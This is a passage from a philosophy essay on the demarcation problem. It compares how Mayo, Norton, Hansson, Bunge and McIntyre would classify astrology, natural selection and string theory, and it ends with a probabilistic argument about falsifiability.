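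String theory has not passed a severe test, while astrologers' claims have failed several. Severity accounts for this difference but does not settle whether string theory is science. It also doesn't distinguish science from carpentry, because a carpenter who breaks a hundred mitre joints may have severely tested a claim about them.

Mayo keeps more of Popper than Lakatos does. In a talk called *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) said that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if little or nothing has been done that would have refuted it. She matches "severely tested" with Popper's "corroborated", though she thinks he never worked out what severity was.

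### The strength of the evidence

Norton thinks it was a mistake to look for a substitute for weighing evidence. The strength of the evidence for a theory is, in his words, "the alpha and the omega of good science". He does not think a single formula can measure that strength. The evidence that energy is conserved is overwhelming, for example, but he sees no point in giving it a probability. People who know a field well have to weigh the evidence, and they may disagree, as geologists did about continental drift.

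Norton supports this with two older arguments that Popper could not do without induction. Hans Reichenbach pointed out that scientists take an inductive risk whenever they accept an observation as true and use it to refute a theory. They also have to choose which of countless conjectures to test, and they choose those that seem promising. Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon added that corroboration only reflects past tests, so it gives no reason to rely on a theory's next prediction.

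Norton still finds unfalsifiability useful as a warning sign. It may mean that no evidence bears on a claim, as with speculation about a universe before the big bang from which no signal could reach us. Or it may mean that supporters are protecting a claim that has failed, as William Barrett did when he suggested that dowsers were clairvoyant.

The warning can be a false alarm. Cosmologists assume that the universe is roughly uniform on a large enough scale. If they find matter unevenly spread, they can say that they need to consider a larger region, and if space is infinite there is always a larger one. Norton does not think this makes modern cosmology defective. A Popperian could reply that cosmologists make the assumption refutable whenever they name a scale, just as physicists made proton decay testable by naming a lifetime.

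Astrology fails Norton's standard because the evidence is against it. Natural selection does well, because the evidence for it counts whether or not anyone predicted it. He thinks only the evidence matters for string theory, and so far there is very little.

That is a fair description of string theory, but it doesn't distinguish a promising idea without evidence from an idle one. Norton would not put speculative cosmologies in the same class as stories about aliens building the pyramids, and he suggests that there may be a category in between. The two differ because archaeologists have evidence against the aliens. But to prefer string theory to another untested guess, physicists have to consider something besides evidence, such as how well it fits with quantum theory and relativity. Norton also doesn't need to distinguish physics from carpentry, because he is sorting good claims from bad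 ones, much as Laudan does.

### Unreliable claims presented as reliable

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts by defining science as the practice that gives us the most reliable statements anyone can make at the time about the subjects it covers. According to Bárdos and Tuboly, he bases his definition of pseudoscience on this one, and calls a statement pseudoscientific if it meets three conditions:

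1. It is about something that science studies, in a broad sense of "science" that includes the humanities.
2. It is so unreliable that nobody can trust it.
3. It belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters try to present it as the most reliable knowledge on the subject.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pseudoscience, Hansson explains why a definition needs both unreliability and a doctrine. A correct description of the structure of DNA in a creationist book is not pseudoscience, because it is reliable, while an incorrect one in a good chemistry book is only a mistake. The third condition also covers a preacher who rejects science altogether and denies that humans and apes share ancestors, because he still presents his view as the truth about the matter.

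Astrology meets all three conditions, except when people offer it only as entertainment. Natural selection doesn't meet the second. String theory is harder to classify. Nobody can yet rely on what it implies about very small distances, and some physicists present it as the best account of quantum gravity. If "unreliable" includes claims not yet shown to be reliable, the definition comes close to classifying string theory as pseudoscience. In the encyclopedia, Hansson suggests a better wording, that the statement conflicts with the most reliable knowledge now available. String theory doesn't conflict with any established result.

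The new wording is hard to apply to people who are right before there is good evidence for their ideas. Alfred Wegener proposed in the 1910s that the continents move, and Bárdos and Tuboly recall that other scientists ridiculed the idea until the evidence improved in the 1960s. In 1925 Wegener was contradicting what most geologists considered reliable knowledge, and he thought his own account was better. Hansson could call him a pseudoscientist, which would be unfair, or say that the geologists' case against him was never reliable enough. The second answer is more plausible, but giving it in 1925 would have required judging the geology.

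Hansson dislikes the word "demarcation" because it suggests a marked border that people can see without expertise. He accepts that the verdict on whether a theory is science can change with time. In his view, Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but anyone who now claimed that it was more than a useful approximation would be promoting pseudoscience.

Hansson's definition classifies a statement only together with the doctrine it belongs to and the way people promote that doctrine, and it doesn't mention falsifiability. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that it relies on a general notion of reliability in science that nobody has supplied. He would look instead at how people make weak claims seem credible, for instance by borrowing technical language, complaining of persecution or explaining away criticism. He thinks there are fewer ways to look right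 than to be wrong. Some of these tricks are what Popper called conventionalist stratagems.

### Lists and their weights

Other philosophers use many criteria at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angelo Fasce collected 70 criteria from 21 published lists. Mario Bunge's list has ten, which apply to whole fields of research. They include a trained community, up-to-date mathematics, a growing stock of tested knowledge and the aim of finding laws. Bunge wanted a science to satisfy all ten at least approximately.

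Bárdos and Tuboly consider a looser rule, that a science must have at least seven of the ten. There would then be

120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176

ways to be a science, counting the combinations of seven, eight, nine and ten features. Two sciences might have only four features in common. This is the kind of family resemblance that Pigliucci had in mind when he compared science to games. He suggests that fuzzy logic, in which something can belong to a class to some degree, could make the idea precise if someone found a way to measure the features.

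The table shows why the weights matter. It gives each field's average under three weightings, using invented marks out of ten for the two features that Pigliucci emphasises.

| Field | Theory | Evidence | Equal weights | Evidence counts three times | Theory counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrology | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evolutionary biology | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| String theory | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

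The weights make no difference to astrology or evolutionary biology. But if the pass mark is 5, string theory barely passes, fails or passes comfortably, depending on which feature we think matters most. Ilmari Hirvonen and Janne Karisto have proposed a system of this kind, but Hansson writes in his entry that there seems to be no principled way to choose the weights. Damian Fernandez-Beanato would take the pass mark from the lowest-scoring field that is clearly a science, but that doesn't settle the weights. Samuel Schindler doubts that a resemblance can make something a science unless we already know which resemblances are relevant.

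A list can also give the wrong field a high score. In the 1930s Joseph Banks Rhine studied telepathy with strict experimental protocols and complex statistics, so his laboratory would score well on method. Lists like Bunge's also apply to whole fields, so they can't be used to assess Popper's complaint that natural selection, a single theory within biology, was almost empty. Testability is usually only one item on the list, so a field can do badly on it and still qualify. This helps the case for counting string theory as science, and it also helps fields like palaeontology, where researchers cannot repeat the events they study.

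### The scientific attitude

In *The Scientific Attitude* (2019), which Bárdos and Tuboly discuss, the philosopher Lee McIntyre distinguishes science by the attitude of the people who do it. They care about empirical evidence and are willing to change their theories when new evidence comes in. McIntyre attributes this attitude to the scientific community more than to individual scientists. Einstein could therefore bet that Dayton Miller's results were wrong, as long as other physicists were prepared to check them.

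Bárdos and Tuboly also prefer an account based on attitude to one based on method, because they think science has no single method. But they point out that some people outside science seem to have the attitude too. Samuel Hahnemann, who founded homeopathy, collected a great deal of data and ran some of the earliest trials. Creationists moved from interpreting the Bible to looking for fossils. Both seem to have cared about what they took to be evidence, and to have changed what they did because of it. Scientists, meanwhile, often reject results from rival laboratories. McIntyre answers that he claims only that the attitude is necessary for science, so he need not count everyone who seems to have it as a scientist.

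The verdict on astrology then depends on whose attitude we consider. Michel Gauquelin withdrew one of his own findings, and 28 astrologers agreed to take Carlson's test, but most astrologers carried on as before. Evolutionary biologists clearly have the attitude, though that doesn't show how much natural selection explains. String theorists are the most awkward case, because their critics complain that they change the theory too readily, for example by making the missing superpartners heavier. Willingness to revise a theory is not enough, because some revisions only rescue it. Popper's rule that a new auxiliary hypothesis must make the system more testable addresses this problem.

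Bárdos and Tuboly think attitudes also matter for persuading people. McIntyre attended flat-earth conferences and concluded that the belief gave people an identity, and that evidence could not change their minds until that identity changed. This may well explain why people hold on to a belief, but they can hold on to true beliefs for the same reason.

### Falsifiability under other names

A Popperian can answer that several of these proposals reintroduce falsifiability under another name. Lakatos requires surprising predictions, and a theory compatible with every observation cannot make any. Mayo requires tests that would probably have refuted a claim if it were false. McIntyre's second commitment is close to Popper's rule of conduct, and McIntyre quotes Popper's remark that the scientific approach is marked by "a highly critical attitude towards our theories". The philosopher Kirsten Walsh,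 whom Bárdos and Tuboly cite, finds three principles in Popper: theories must be falsifiable, their supporters must test them and reject those that fail, and it is rational to prefer theories that have survived. On her reading, critics like Laudan attack the first principle and overlook the other two.

This is largely right about Mayo and McIntyre. It is less convincing about Lakatos, who agreed that predictions must be risky but denied that a refutation is a reason to abandon a programme. And if Popper's view needs all three principles, falsifiability is only part of his criterion, even though he wrote "if and only if" in 1982.

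The Popperian answer can be extended to Norton with a little probability theory. For any hypothesis H and possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

The probability of a hypothesis H before we look for a result E is an average of its probabilities after seeing E and after failing to see it. If seeing E would make H more probable, failing to see E must make it less probable. An observation can therefore support a claim only if the opposite result would have counted against it.

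But counting against a claim is much weaker than contradicting it. Suppose we give "some protons decay" an even chance of being true and, if it is true, a tank has a one in ten chance of recording a decay this year. If we ignore false signals, recording a decay would make us certain that the claim is true, while a year without one would lower its probability only from 50 to about 47 per cent. Evidence can therefore count for or against the claim, even though it is unfalsifiable in Popper's sense. A Popperian who uses this argument also has to accept that evidence can make theories more probable, which Popper denied.

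The answer does not work against Hansson. If someone says that God made the world last Thursday, complete with fossils and memories, Hansson can call the claim unreliable because nobody has any reason to believe it. He does not need to find a test that it fails.
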